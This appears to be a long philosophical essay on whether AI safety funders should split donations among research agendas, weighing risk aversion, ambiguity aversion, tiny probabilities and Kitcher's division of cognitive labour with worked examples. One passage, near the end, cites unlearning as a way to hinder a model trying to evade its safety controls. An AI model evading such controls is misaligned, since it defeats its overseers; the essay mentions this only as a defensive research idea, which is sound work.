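The dominance argument does not carry over to ambiguity aversion about one's own difference. If one option stochastically dominates another under every probability the giver considers plausible, its expected value is higher under each of them. Subtracting the background takes the same amount off both options under any given probability, so the expected difference it makes is also higher under each. Its lowest and highest expected differences are therefore both higher, and α-maximin ranks it higher. Greaves suggests in the talk that ambiguity aversion about one's own difference may be on firmer ground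 than risk aversion about it. Anyone unpersuaded by the cases with two givers would have no objection of this kind to a giver who splits because the odds are unknown.

A funder's reason to split her money would still have to be about the difference she herself makes. Greaves and colleagues describe Catalina, who can build relationships with two political parties before an election whose odds nobody knows, and can later improve the nation's welfare in proportion to her relationship with the winner. Working with both parties makes her own contribution predictable. If she instead disliked ambiguity about how the nation would fare, she would tend to work only with the party whose victory would otherwise be worse for the nation. Similarly, a funder who disliked ambiguity about the future would tend to back the agenda that matters most if things are going badly.

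### Keeping the attitude for safe cases

Clatterbuck suggests restricting difference-making risk aversion to cases where it can't favour a dominated option, and offers a test for identifying them. If the background is independent of what the options do, and one option's worst result is better than another's, then the second option can't dominate the first. She thinks splitting between charities probably passes this test.

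Clatterbuck's test works if there is a limit to how bad the background could be, but Tarsney's example contradicts it if there is no limit. Doing nothing has a better worst result than a gamble that might lead to a death, so a giver who does nothing can pass the test. Yet the gamble dominates doing nothing once the background is wide enough.

The restriction also doesn't prevent collective defeat. In the case of the two organisations, splitting isn't dominated from either one's point of view. If the second backs B, the first chooses between a total of 20 for certain and a total of 10 or 29, and neither option dominates the other. Each organisation therefore obeys the restriction, but together they still end up with 19.

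The restriction also makes a giver's choices inconsistent. Suppose the coin example with x = 1 has an added "middle" option that does 5 units of good on heads and 12 on tails. The world's total good is then 15 or 12, so the middle option neither dominates nor is dominated by Level or the sweetened swap. On the square-root scale, Level scores 3.16, the middle option 2.85 and the sweetened swap 2.29.

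- Between Level and the middle option, she picks Level.
- Between the middle option and the sweetened swap, she picks the middle option.
- Between Level and the sweetened swap, she picks the sweetened swap, because it dominates Level.

Her preferences form a cycle. When all three options are available, she rules out Level and picks the middle option, but she would pick Level if the sweetened swap were not available.

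### Caring about the group's difference

Another reply is that people should be averse to risk in the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues accept that this would rule out strong collective defeat within the group. Rio and Renzo, thinking as a pair, would compare three lives for certain with four lives for certain.

The same problem can then arise between groups. If the AI safety field cares about its combined difference and the biosecurity field cares about its own, the two fields can be in the position of Rio and Renzo. Only a group that includes everyone avoids this, because there is no one outside it to conflict with.

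Even then, the attitude does not become ordinary benevolence, as Greaves and colleagues suspected it would, because the background also depends on nature. Suppose all of humanity faced the coin example as a single agent. Doing nothing would leave the world at 10 or 0, depending on the coin. If humanity were averse to risk in its own difference, it would choose Level and turn down the sweetened swap. In AI safety, the background includes whether a given danger is real, which no group of givers decides. Making the group larger therefore answers the argument from collective defeat but not the argument from dominance.

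### Changing the baseline

St Jules objects to giving inaction a special status. In his example, acting and doing nothing each have a 50% chance of leading to a tornado, but in opposite states of the world. Compared with doing nothing, acting prevents a tornado in one state and causes one in the other. A giver who weights harm more heavily than benefit would therefore do nothing, even if acting also did a little good.

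The special baseline can also stop her from persuading other people to be more careful. Suppose another funder is about to make a grant that is equally likely to do 20 units of good or 10 units of harm. With one phone call, she could persuade them to fund a project that does 6 units of good for certain. The call would raise the average from 5 to 6 and remove the risk. But compared with not calling, it loses 14 units if the grant would have gone well and gains 16 if it would have gone badly. If she gives losses triple weight, the call scores −13 on average, so she doesn't make it.

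St Jules proposes several repairs, each of which solves only part of the problem.

The giver can compare in both directions, scoring acting against doing nothing, then doing nothing against acting, and subtracting the second score from the first. This makes her indifferent in the tornado case. But if she gives harm triple weight, the subtraction turns every difference d into 4d, whether it is a gain or a loss. She then ranks options by expected value, so she is no longer risk averse.

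St Jules's S-shaped curve, which flattens out at both ends, also makes the altruist indifferent in the tornado case. It doesn't help with the coin example, where no option does any harm and she still picks Level on the square-root scale.

The giver can sort the states, matching the worst result of an option with the worst result of doing nothing, the next worst with the next worst, and so on, and then take the differences. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, Level gives 10 or 20, and the sweetened swap gives 10 or 20 + x. The sorted differences are 10 and 10 for Level, and 10 and 10 + x for the sweetened swap, so she picks the sweetened swap. This method never favours a stochastically dominated option. In the version of the A/B example where A's danger lowers the world's value by 10 units, it also leads her to back A alone.

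St Jules acknowledges that sorting has drawbacks. The sorted differences compare results from different states, so they are no longer differences the giver would make in any state. The giver also has to know the whole background, including how things stand for people her gift doesn't affect.

It doesn't prevent collective defeat either. Suppose the second organisation backs B. If the first does nothing, the total is 0 or 20. If it splits, the total is 10 or 29, so the sorted differences from doing nothing are 10 and 9. If it specialises, the total is 20 for certain, so the sorted differences are 20 and 0. The first organisation therefore still splits, and it also prefers to split if the second does.

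**Using every option as a baseline.** The giver compares each option with all the others and adds up the scores. In the coin example with x = 1, suppose she scores a loss as minus the square root of its size. If Level and the sweetened swap are the only options, she picks the sweetened swap, which loses 10 on heads and gains 11 on tails relative to Level. If she can also do nothing, Level's total is 3.09 and the sweetened swap's is 2.37, so she picks Level, even though the added option is one she would never choose. St Jules accepts that most of his proposals have this feature, and he finds it tolerable where there is a good explanation for it.

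Dropping the fixed baseline and comparing options only in pairs avoids that but leads to cycles, as Greaves and colleagues also point out. Suppose that, in three equally likely states, one project does 3, 2 and 1 units of good, a second does 2, 1 and 3, and a third does 1, 3 and 2. Scored in the same way, the first project beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, even though each is equally likely to do 1, 2 or 3 units of good.

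Treating every option as a baseline can also make a giver favor long shots more than a risk-neutral giver would. St Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The gamble will probably save one life fewer than the sure thing, but the sure thing has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 999,999 fewer than the gamble. If the giver counts gains at face value but squares losses, the gamble scores 0 against the sure thing, and the sure thing scores about minus one million against the gamble. The giver would then choose the gamble, which almost certainly saves no one, despite wanting to be surer of making a difference.

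### How far the arguments reach

The arguments are aimed at people who want to do good and think difference-making risk aversion is a way of doing it. Greaves and colleagues claim only that these preferences are not purely benevolent, not that they are irrational, and their examples give little reason to think they are irrational. A giver who scores the difference she makes by its square root has a consistent ranking of the options in any one choice. She never prefers an option that is worse in every state, and she always prefers a better chance of making a larger difference.

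Rio and Renzo's preferences aren't self-defeating either. If both had chosen the risky project, one of them would have saved nobody and, caring about the difference they personally made, would have preferred that both had chosen the safe project. When both choose the safe project, the loss falls on the people they could have saved.

Whether the preferences are morally wrong depends on what else matters besides benevolence, such as a giver's wish for a meaningful life. Greaves and colleagues think benevolence is the most important consideration in many situations, and that departing from it is then wrong. Spending other people's donations on preventing a catastrophe seems to be one of those situations.

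Splitting money between agendas is not itself evidence of difference-making risk aversion, since caution about how the world turns out can lead to the same choice. To find out which attitude it has, an organisation can imagine that exactly one of two agendas, A and B, is sound, and that a partner of the same size has already committed all its money to B. If it would then put everything into A, it cares about how the world turns out. If it would still split, it wants to be sure that its own money makes a difference.

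## Whether risk attitudes matter when the stake is one catastrophe

In the examples so far, more money buys more units of good. Many people who fund AI safety instead want to prevent a single catastrophe, such as human extinction. The catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so a gift can only change its probability. In that case a giver will back the same agenda whether she is risk-neutral, cautious about the world, or cautious about the difference she makes.

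### Two outcomes

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the giver does nothing. Her gift lowers it by 0.0020 percentage points if she spends it all on agenda A, by 0.0018 if she spends it all on B, and by 0.0019 if she splits it evenly. These numbers are invented, and the reductions are far larger than most individuals could achieve, but the argument works for a gift of any size.

| Option | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance that the gift prevents it |
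|---|---|---|
| All on A | 90.0020% | 20 in a million |
| Even split | 90.0019% | 19 in a million |
| All on B | 90.0018% | 18 in a million |

Let G be the value of the world without the catastrophe, C its value with the catastrophe, and p the chance of avoiding it.

- A risk-neutral giver values an option at C + p × (G − C).
- A giver who scores outcomes on a rising curve u, such as the square root, values it at u(C) + p × (u(G) − u(C)).
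- A giver who uses risk-weighted expected utility values it at C + r(p) × (G − C).

All three values rise with p, so all three givers choose A. The shape of the curve u makes no difference, because the calculations use only two points on it. If the function r were flat over some stretch, the third giver might be indifferent between A and the split, but she would never prefer the split.

The same proof covers a giver who is risk averse about the difference she makes, provided her gift can't cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. That difference is then G − C if the gift prevents the catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Since there are only two possible outcomes, she wants the highest chance of the better one. That chance is 20 in a million if she gives everything to A and 19 in a million if she splits.

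Splitting helped in the two-unit example because halving the money halved the amount of good done without changing the chance of doing it. Here, halving the money halves the chance and leaves the amount the same. An even split is therefore equivalent to tossing a coin and giving everything to A on heads and everything to B on tails, which can't be better than giving everything to A.

If the gift might backfire, a giver who is risk-averse about the difference she makes may disagree with the others about which agenda is best. Suppose A has a 30-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 10-in-a-million chance of causing one, while B has a 19-in-a-million chance of preventing one and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing one. The net reductions are still 20 and 18 in a million, so a giver who cares about the world still chooses A. A giver who gives harm three times the weight scores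 A at 30 − 30 = 0 and B at 19 − 3 = 16, so she chooses B. An even split scores 8, which is less than B, so she has no reason to diversify.

### Why splitting still feels safer

Suppose each agenda's assumptions independently have a 0.5 probability of being true, and an agenda does nothing if its assumptions are false. The table shows how much each option lowers the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

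| Option | Both true | Only A's true | Only B's true | Neither true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| Even split | 0.0038 | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0 | 0.0019 |

Backing only A has a 50% chance of not lowering the risk of catastrophe at all, and splitting cuts that chance to 25%. A giver who thinks of the reduction in risk as the difference she makes will feel safer splitting, as she did in the two-unit example.

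But a reduction in risk only changes the probability of an outcome. Even if A's assumptions are true, a reduction of 0.0040 percentage points prevents the catastrophe in only one case in 25,000. In the other 24,999, the world turns out as it would have without her.

She could reply that she values having lowered the risk, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. She then has to decide which facts to treat as settled when she measures the reduction. If she treats none as settled, A is certain to lower the risk by 0.0020 percentage points, and the split is certain to lower it by 0.0019. If she treats every relevant fact as settled, each option either prevents the catastrophe or doesn't, and A is still better because it is more likely to prevent it. She prefers the split only if she treats the truth of the agendas' assumptions as settled and leaves everything else to chance.

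A researcher might have a personal reason to measure her work this way, such as wanting to know that her career rested on sound assumptions. But that wish does not make her more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

### Leaving existential risk altogether

When the stake is one catastrophe, a donor who is risk-averse about the difference she makes has a reason to stop funding AI safety altogether, but no reason to split her money between agendas. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Evie has 1,000 dollars and believes that preventing human extinction does the most good in expectation. She also knows that her money will almost certainly achieve next to nothing, because its chance of preventing extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. Giving to a global health charity would have a much higher chance of doing a modest amount of good. Many people in her position choose the health charity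 and say they want to avoid risk.

Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) asks whether a donor who ignores very small probabilities should still care most about the long-run future. On its figures, $10,000 either saves 2.5 lives through bednets or lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by 1 in 10 billion. The second figure assumes that a billion dollars would cut that chance from 0.1% to 0.099%. The table shows how many future lives must be at stake before AI safety becomes the better choice for each kind of donor, using r(p) = p² for both kinds of risk aversion.

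| Attitude | Future lives needed |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 25 billion |
| Cautious about the world | 12.5 billion |
| Cautious about one's own difference | 250 billion billion |

Safety work appeals most to a giver who is risk-averse about how the world turns out, because it insures against the worst outcome. A giver who is risk-averse about the difference she makes needs 10 billion times as many lives at stake as a risk-neutral giver to favor it. Even if 11 billion people at a time lived on Earth for the next billion years, the number of lives would fall short of that threshold by a factor of more than a thousand. The threshold is the same if she values the lives she saves by their square root.

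So risk aversion about the difference one makes favors bednets, or some other cause with surer results, over a mixture of safety agendas. A giver who cites it to justify splitting her money among several ways of preventing extinction should explain why she funds any of them. Greaves and colleagues note that risk aversion about how the world goes gives Evie no such reason to leave extinction prevention. It might well strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, though it can also weaken it.

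Much also depends on the probability that a donation makes the difference. At Kosonen's rate, Evie's 1,000 dollars would have a 1 in 100 billion chance, ten trillion times higher than the 1 in a trillion trillion chance in her own example. If the lower figure were right, even a risk-neutral giver would need about 250 billion trillion future lives at stake.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Evie could instead defend the health charity by saying that people should ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, and the mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768.

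A rule that ignores chances below a threshold never favours splitting between A and B. Under Buffon's threshold, the giver ignores the 20-in-a-million chance that A prevents the catastrophe, and the smaller chances for B and the split, so she is indifferent among the three. Under Condorcet's, she ignores none of these chances and chooses A.

The rule also depends on focusing on the difference one makes oneself. As Greaves and colleagues point out, Evie's own chance of tipping the outcome is tiny. The chance of extinction itself may be quite large, so a rule that ignored only unlikely outcomes would not tell her to disregard extinction.

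Kosonen examines a version of the rule designed to fit Evie's reasoning. The giver compares each option with doing nothing and sorts the possibilities into three states: the catastrophe happens whatever she does, it happens unless she gives, or it doesn't happen whatever she does. If the second state is improbable enough, she ignores it, and giving to AI safety then looks no better than doing nothing.

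The result depends on how the decision-maker sorts the possibilities. An AI catastrophe could happen in thousands of ways, and if she counted each one as a separate state, she could ignore all of them. Sorting by the value of the outcomes looks less arbitrary, but it can lead her to choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse than another available option.

Kosonen's example has two space programmes that might extend humanity's time beyond the one billion years it has left on Earth. The table shows how many billions of years humanity survives under each, leaving out a small cost that is the same for both.

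| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better if event 2 happens and otherwise the same. Suppose the giver ignores any state with a probability of 2% or less. Under programme 1, humanity has a 2% probability of surviving for five billion years, so she ignores that state and values the programme at 1.03. Under programme 2, the five-billion-year state has a probability of 1%, so she ignores it too, but event 2 now counts towards the two-billion-year state, which she keeps. She values programme 2 at 1.04 and chooses it. Difference-making risk aversion at least avoids this mistake when only one person is choosing.

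Both attitudes lead to collective defeat. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems are available, each with a tiny chance of success and a small launch cost. For illustration, suppose 100,000 people each run one system, and each system has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If everyone launches, the chance of stopping it is above 99%. Under Buffon's threshold, each operator ignores the chance that their own launch will matter, so nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

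Kosonen suggests that people can avoid the problem by considering the chance that they all make a difference together. But then the rule no longer excuses Evie, because AI safety donors as a group are much more likely to prevent a catastrophe than any one of them. On Kosonen's figures, a billion dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Kosonen calls this estimate conservative. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% instead of 0.1%, the reduction would be 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

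A commenter on *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, an online post about the paper, objects that someone who cares only about consequences should compare the options she has, and what a whole group could do isn't one of them. The objection may be right, but it doesn't justify the rule, because each operator still refuses to launch when the group's chances are left out.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* says that treating tiny probabilities as zero is appealing because the rule is simple and stops minute chances of enormous benefits from dictating every decision. It lists arbitrariness and the risk of ignoring important outcomes among the main objections. Someone who distrusts an estimate of one in a trillion trillion can lower it, or ask what evidence supports it, without ignoring every small chance.

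### When there are more than two outcomes

The two-outcome proof fails if catastrophes differ in severity. Suppose the world is worth 100 if AI goes well, 60 after a partial disaster and 0 after extinction. Agenda A turns a partial disaster into a good outcome in 20 cases in a million, and agenda B turns extinction into a good outcome in 9 cases in a million. Per million cases, A adds 20 × 40 = 800 units of value and B adds 9 × 100 = 900.

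A risk-neutral giver and one who applies r(p) = p² to the value of the world both choose B. A giver who scores the difference she makes by its square root chooses A, which scores 126 to B's 90. She prefers a larger chance of preventing a less severe outcome to a smaller chance of preventing a worse one. Splitting scores 108, so she still backs only one agenda, but A is the wrong choice if her aim is to do the most good.

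The case for splitting returns if the harm comes as many separate disasters. Suppose AI systems would cause hundreds of serious incidents, and that if A's assumptions are true, the whole gift would prevent about 20 of them and half the gift about 10. Half the money would do about half as much good with the same probability, as in the two-unit example, so a giver who is risk-averse about the difference she makes has the same reason to split as before. She therefore first needs to decide whether she expects one decisive event or many separate accidents.

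### When nobody knows the probabilities

The proof also assumes that each option has a definite probability of preventing the catastrophe. Suppose that exactly one agenda's assumptions are true, and that A's are true with a probability anywhere from 25% to 75%. Funding A lowers the risk by 0.0040 percentage points if its assumptions are true, and funding B lowers it by 0.0036 if B's are. This is the earlier case of linked probabilities, with reductions in risk instead of units of good. A giver who dislikes ambiguity about her own difference, and follows the α-maximin rule with α = 0.75, values funding A at 0.0015 percentage points and splitting at about 0.0019. She therefore splits her money, even though there are only two outcomes.

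Ambiguity about the world can instead favor a single bet. Suppose a catastrophe is much more likely if A's assumptions are true. The most pessimistic estimate of the world's prospects is then the one in which those assumptions have a 75% probability, and money spent on A also does the most good under that estimate. If a giver assigns that estimate a weight of 0.75, A is worth 0.0025, the split 0.0019 and B 0.00135, so the giver puts everything into A.

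Greaves and colleagues make a similar distinction about Evie's choice between causes. Trials and feedback help to show what a well-chosen health programme achieves, while the effects of work on AI risk are often guesswork, so a giver who dislikes ambiguity about the difference she makes will lean towards health. But the probability of extinction is already very unclear, and they see no particular reason to think that working to prevent it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous. They add that health programmes also have ambiguous effects on the distant future.

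### Futures worse than extinction

Risk aversion about how the world turns out usually favours preventing catastrophe, because catastrophe is the worst outcome. But if humanity could survive in misery, that future could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew's (2022) *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is the most urgent priority. He assumes four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

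| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A gift to reduce extinction risk shifts a probability of 1 in 100,000 from extinction to the other three futures, in proportion to their current probabilities. A risk-neutral giver values this at about a billion happy years, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one.

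For a giver with r(p) = p^1.5, the miserable future has almost five times the weight of the happy one. The gift raises the chance of both, and she values it at about minus 9 million. By the same reasoning, she would prefer a charity that made a painless end to humanity slightly more likely. This requires moderate caution. She is roughly indifferent between a sure 35 and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

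The result depends heavily on numbers for which there is little evidence. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, the same giver would value the gift positively. Pettigrew found that the result held whatever probability he gave to extinction, but it was less stable when the money also made better futures more likely relative to worse ones. With an exponent of 1.5, a fairly small improvement of this kind made preventing extinction the better choice, whereas with an exponent of 2 even a large one did not.

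Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this. He expects many readers to reject the longtermist's account of value, or the focus on consequences alone, and he is agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

### Whose caution counts

So far the argument applies only to givers who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by adapting Buchak's default of caution when choosing for others. In his example, eight roped climbers reach a dangerous section, and the leader has no time to consult them. The climbers agree about the value of reaching the summit, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is, but five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a choice that might harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

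Pettigrew's principle for choosing on other people's behalf is weaker than Buchak's. Buchak assumes the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless the person's own is known, while Pettigrew uses a weighted average of people's attitudes and considers evidence about what those attitudes are. But since most people dislike risk and future people probably will too, he thinks even a risk-neutral giver may have to choose cautiously for them.

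Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for people's risk attitudes doesn't support this step. In his main example, a 100-ticket lottery decides how well off Afryea and Beom-seok will be. His prizes are sums of money, but this version uses units of wellbeing, with amounts chosen so that the example works with r(p) = p².

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
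|---|---|---|---|
| Option E: Afryea | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Option E: Beom-seok | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Option F: Afryea | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option F: Beom-seok | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Both people prefer F. Afryea values F at 10 and E at 9.90, while Beom-seok values F at 0.20 and E at 0.12. Yet total wellbeing is the same under both options, at 10, 30 or 10 depending on the ticket. Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a shared attitude to risk to the total, so it ranks E and F equally. Mogensen thinks that anyone who wants to respect people's attitudes should choose F.

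Choosing F means working out each person's prospects first and then combining them. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are can't do this, because every ticket leads to equally good outcomes under E and F. Pettigrew addresses his argument to people who care only about outcomes, so he can't easily switch to this method.

Pettigrew replies that a giver needs to justify to others only her choice of a risk function, since other standards settle the probabilities and values. Where several risk functions are reasonable, she has no special reason to favor her own, so she should use one based on other people's. Mogensen answers that if no risk function is privileged, someone who cares only about outcomes should conclude that she may use any of them. A duty to use other people's has to come from an ideal of respect, and he thinks such an ideal would also forbid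 choosing E when both people prefer F. This answer is convincing, because it is hard to see how E could be justified to either of them.

Extinction raises a further problem, because it affects who will exist. A person's risk-weighted prospects depend on how well off she would be in every possible outcome, and Mogensen argues that she has no level of wellbeing in an outcome where she never exists. Some philosophers assign her a wellbeing of zero in such outcomes, which he finds very hard to believe. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids the problem, but then respect for risk attitudes gives almost no guidance about the long-run future.

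Mogensen's objections don't affect a giver who is herself risk-averse about how the world turns out and thinks a long, miserable future is possible. She can't rank safety agendas only by how much each lowers the chance of extinction, because she also cares what kind of survival each makes more likely. Suppose agenda A lowers the chance of extinction slightly more than agenda B, but B also makes it less likely that a small group could use AI to oppress everyone else permanently. She may prefer B, even though a giver who considered only extinction would choose A.

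## When a risk-neutral giver should still spread

The one charity theorem shows that a risk-neutral giver with a small gift should back one agenda. But the theorem treats everyone else's giving as fixed, so it doesn't settle how the whole field, meaning everyone who funds or works on AI safety, should divide its resources, or what a giver who supplies a large part of them should do. At that scale, expected value alone can favour spreading, though not because separate agendas are independent bets, as people often claim.

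The examples that follow use invented numbers. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that one successful agenda is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why independence is not enough

Suppose agendas A and B would both succeed eventually if people kept paying for them. Work on A succeeds at a constant rate of 1 per unit of money, and work on B at a rate of 0.9. A constant rate means that each small sum has the same chance of bringing success, however much earlier money has failed. The chance that x units on A all fail is then e^−x, which is 37% after one unit and 14% after two. The chance that y units on B all fail is e^−0.9y. The agendas are independent, so the chance that both fail is

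e^−x × e^−0.9y = e^−(x + 0.9y).

The field does best when it maximizes x + 0.9y. Each unit moved from B to A adds 0.1 to that sum, so everything should go to A, even if one funder controls all the money. With 4 units, backing A alone fails 1.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for an even split.

Diminishing returns favour spreading only when money spent on one agenda makes that agenda a worse buy compared with the others. Here the first unit spent on A raises the chance of success by 63 percentage points and the second by only 23, so returns diminish. But money spent on A reduces the value of further money in both agendas by the same proportion, because a later success matters only if everything before it has failed.

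### Agendas that may rest on a mistake

In that example, enough money is bound to make either agenda succeed. A real agenda may rest on false assumptions, and then no amount of money will make it work. Suppose A has a 0.5 probability of being sound, and B independently has a 0.4 probability. A sound agenda succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of money, and an unsound one never succeeds. After x units on A and y on B, the chance that both have failed is

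(0.5 + 0.5e^−x) × (0.6 + 0.4e^−y).

| How the field spends 4 units | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All on A | 49% |
| 3 on A, 1 on B | 61% |
| 2.2 on A, 1.8 on B (the best division) | 63% |
| 2 on each | 63% |
| All on B | 39% |

Backing A alone gives the field at most a 50% chance of success, because there is a 50% chance that A is unsound. Spreading raises that limit to 70%.

The gain comes from learning from failure. A sound agenda would probably succeed within the first few units, so each failed unit should make people doubt A more. The probability that A is sound falls from 50% to 27% after one failed unit and to 12% after two, which lowers the value of the next unit. B's probability of being sound stays at 40% until someone funds B, so each failure in A makes A a worse buy compared with B. Doubt about soundness therefore creates the diminishing returns that the previous example lacked.

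At the best division, each agenda has about a 10% probability of being sound if neither has succeeded. A takes more unsuccessful spending to fall that far because it starts with better odds, 1 to 1 against 2 to 3 for B. The extra spending on A is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the odds, ln 1.5, or about 0.4 units, however much the field spends. A field with less than 0.4 units should therefore put everything into A, while a field with 40 units should divide them almost equally.

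Nobody knows which of these the real field resembles. A should get 0.4 units before B gets anything, which would give A a one-in-three chance of success if it were sound. So the field should start on B once its spending would give a sound A that chance. If B were 45% likely to be sound instead of 40%, the field should start on it sooner, once a sound A would have an 18% chance. Someone who thinks that even a correct approach to AI safety needs hundreds of billions of dollars should want the field to concentrate its present budget, while someone who thinks a few hundred million dollars would usually be enough should want the field to spread it.

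Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a similar condition for a scientific community choosing between two methods. In Kitcher's model, n workers give a method a p × (1 − e^−kn) chance of success, where p is the method's promise and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. The model assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. A community of N workers should then use both methods whenever

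ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN.

The giver should therefore split its budget if the budget is large, if the agendas respond quickly to work, or if they are similarly promising. If A has a promise of 0.5 and B has 0.4, with k = 1 and 4 units of work, the best split is 2.1 units for A and 1.9 for B. The chance of success is then 78%, which is higher than before because the two agendas never both succeed.

### How a field can spread when its members don't

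Now suppose the field has already spent 2 units on each agenda, neither has succeeded yet, and a newcomer has 0.4 units to give. The field's split is close to the best one, but slightly underfunds A. Over all 4.4 units, the chance of success is 64.3% if the newcomer gives everything to A, 64.2% if she splits evenly and 63.9% if she gives everything to B. She should therefore fund only A, even though the field as a whole is right to fund both. Only a newcomer with more than about 0.4 units should split. With a full unit, she should give about 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B.

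The field can reach the best division even if no giver splits their money. Suppose forty givers arrive one after another with 0.1 units each, and each chooses whichever agenda does more good at that point. The first five choose A, and the rest alternate between B and A, so A ends with 2.2 units and B with 1.8. If all forty ignored one another's gifts and went only by the original odds, they would all choose A, and the chance of success would be 49% instead of 63%.

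Kitcher illustrates that mistake with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives an individual a better chance of success than guesswork and model-building. Since they are all rational, they all use crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure. Kitcher also gives a real example from the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that the continents could not have moved. The geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people kept working on it.

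Scientists who want personal credit may avoid the chemists' mistake, since each gets a smaller share of it in a crowded method. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2003) similarly explains science's custom of rewarding only the first discoverer as a way of dividing resources well between research programmes. Suppose that, in Kitcher's model with the figures above, everyone working on a successful agenda has an equal chance of the credit. Researchers who want the credit then divide themselves about 2.3 to 1.7, and the chance of success is 77.6%, against 77.9% at the best division.

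They still crowd slightly too much into A. The economics paper *On the Direction of Innovation* explains that part of an entrant's gain in a research race comes out of the expected returns of those already in it. A researcher who wants the field to succeed should therefore count only the successes that would not have happened without her.

### When success needs both agendas

The case for spreading is stronger when no agenda is enough by itself. Suppose A and B have the same chances of being sound as before, but the world is safe only if both succeed. The chance of success is then

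0.5 × (1 − e^−x) × 0.4 × (1 − e^−y).

Backing A alone now achieves nothing. The best division is 2 units each, which gives a 15% chance of success. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 don't affect this division because they multiply the whole expression. The field should fund the less promising agenda as much as A, since A's success is worthless unless the other agenda also succeeds.

A small giver should still back one agenda, the one that has fallen behind in funding. If the field has spent 3 units on A and 1 on B, the next small sum does about eleven times as much good in B. She should switch to an even split only if her gift is large enough to close the 2-unit gap.

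Few safety agendas are complementary in this strict sense, but many would help each other. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, could be used to erase what the model knows about its own safety controls. AI control might then work better, because a model trying to evade the controls would know less about them. A funder who has paid for a lot of control research might therefore do more good with an unlearning grant than they would expect from judging unlearning on its own.

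### Thresholds

Extra money often does little until a project reaches a workable size. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* points out that a new organisation's seed money can be far more important than later donations, because it decides whether the organisation gets started. The first few employees may also be much better qualified than later ones.

Kitcher uses a second curve for this situation. It rises slowly at first, then quickly once there is a critical mass of workers, and then flattens out. The table applies this curve to two agendas, A and B, that never both succeed. Each reaches its maximum chance of success with 100 researchers, which is 50% for A and 40% for B.

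| Researchers in the field | All on A | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 14% |
| 100 | 50% | 45% |
| 150 | 50% | 76% |
| 200 | 50% | 90% |

A small field should concentrate on one agenda, because splitting would leave both below critical mass, but a large field should spread out because adding people to agenda A beyond the first 100 doesn't help.

It is hard for individuals to shift a field from one approach to a split between two. If all 150 researchers in a field work on A, the first to leave for B raises the chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points, while seventy moving together raise it by 26. If her work on A still helped even slightly, the first researcher would do more good by staying. A large funder can solve this by paying for a whole group to move at once.

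Grantmakers also have funding thresholds. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety and similar work, needed well over 1 million dollars a year, enough to fund roughly ten person-years of work. The fund recorded only 1.2 million dollars of grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction, so its small size may not have been the cause.

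### Learning from the first attempt

Givers who can learn as they go have another reason to fund more than one agenda, though usually not at the same time. In the earlier two-unit example, A does 10 units of good per unit of money if its danger is real, B does 9 if its danger is real, and each danger has a 0.5 probability of being real. Now the good adds up across both agendas, instead of one success being enough, and the giver has 4 units of money to spend over two rounds. Spending a unit on an agenda in the first round reveals whether its danger is real.

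| Plan | Expected good |
|---|---|
| Put all 4 units into A without learning | 20 |
| Test A and B with 1 unit each, then put 2 units into the better one that works | 24 |
| Test A with 1 unit, then put 3 units into A if it works and into B if it doesn't | 26.75 |

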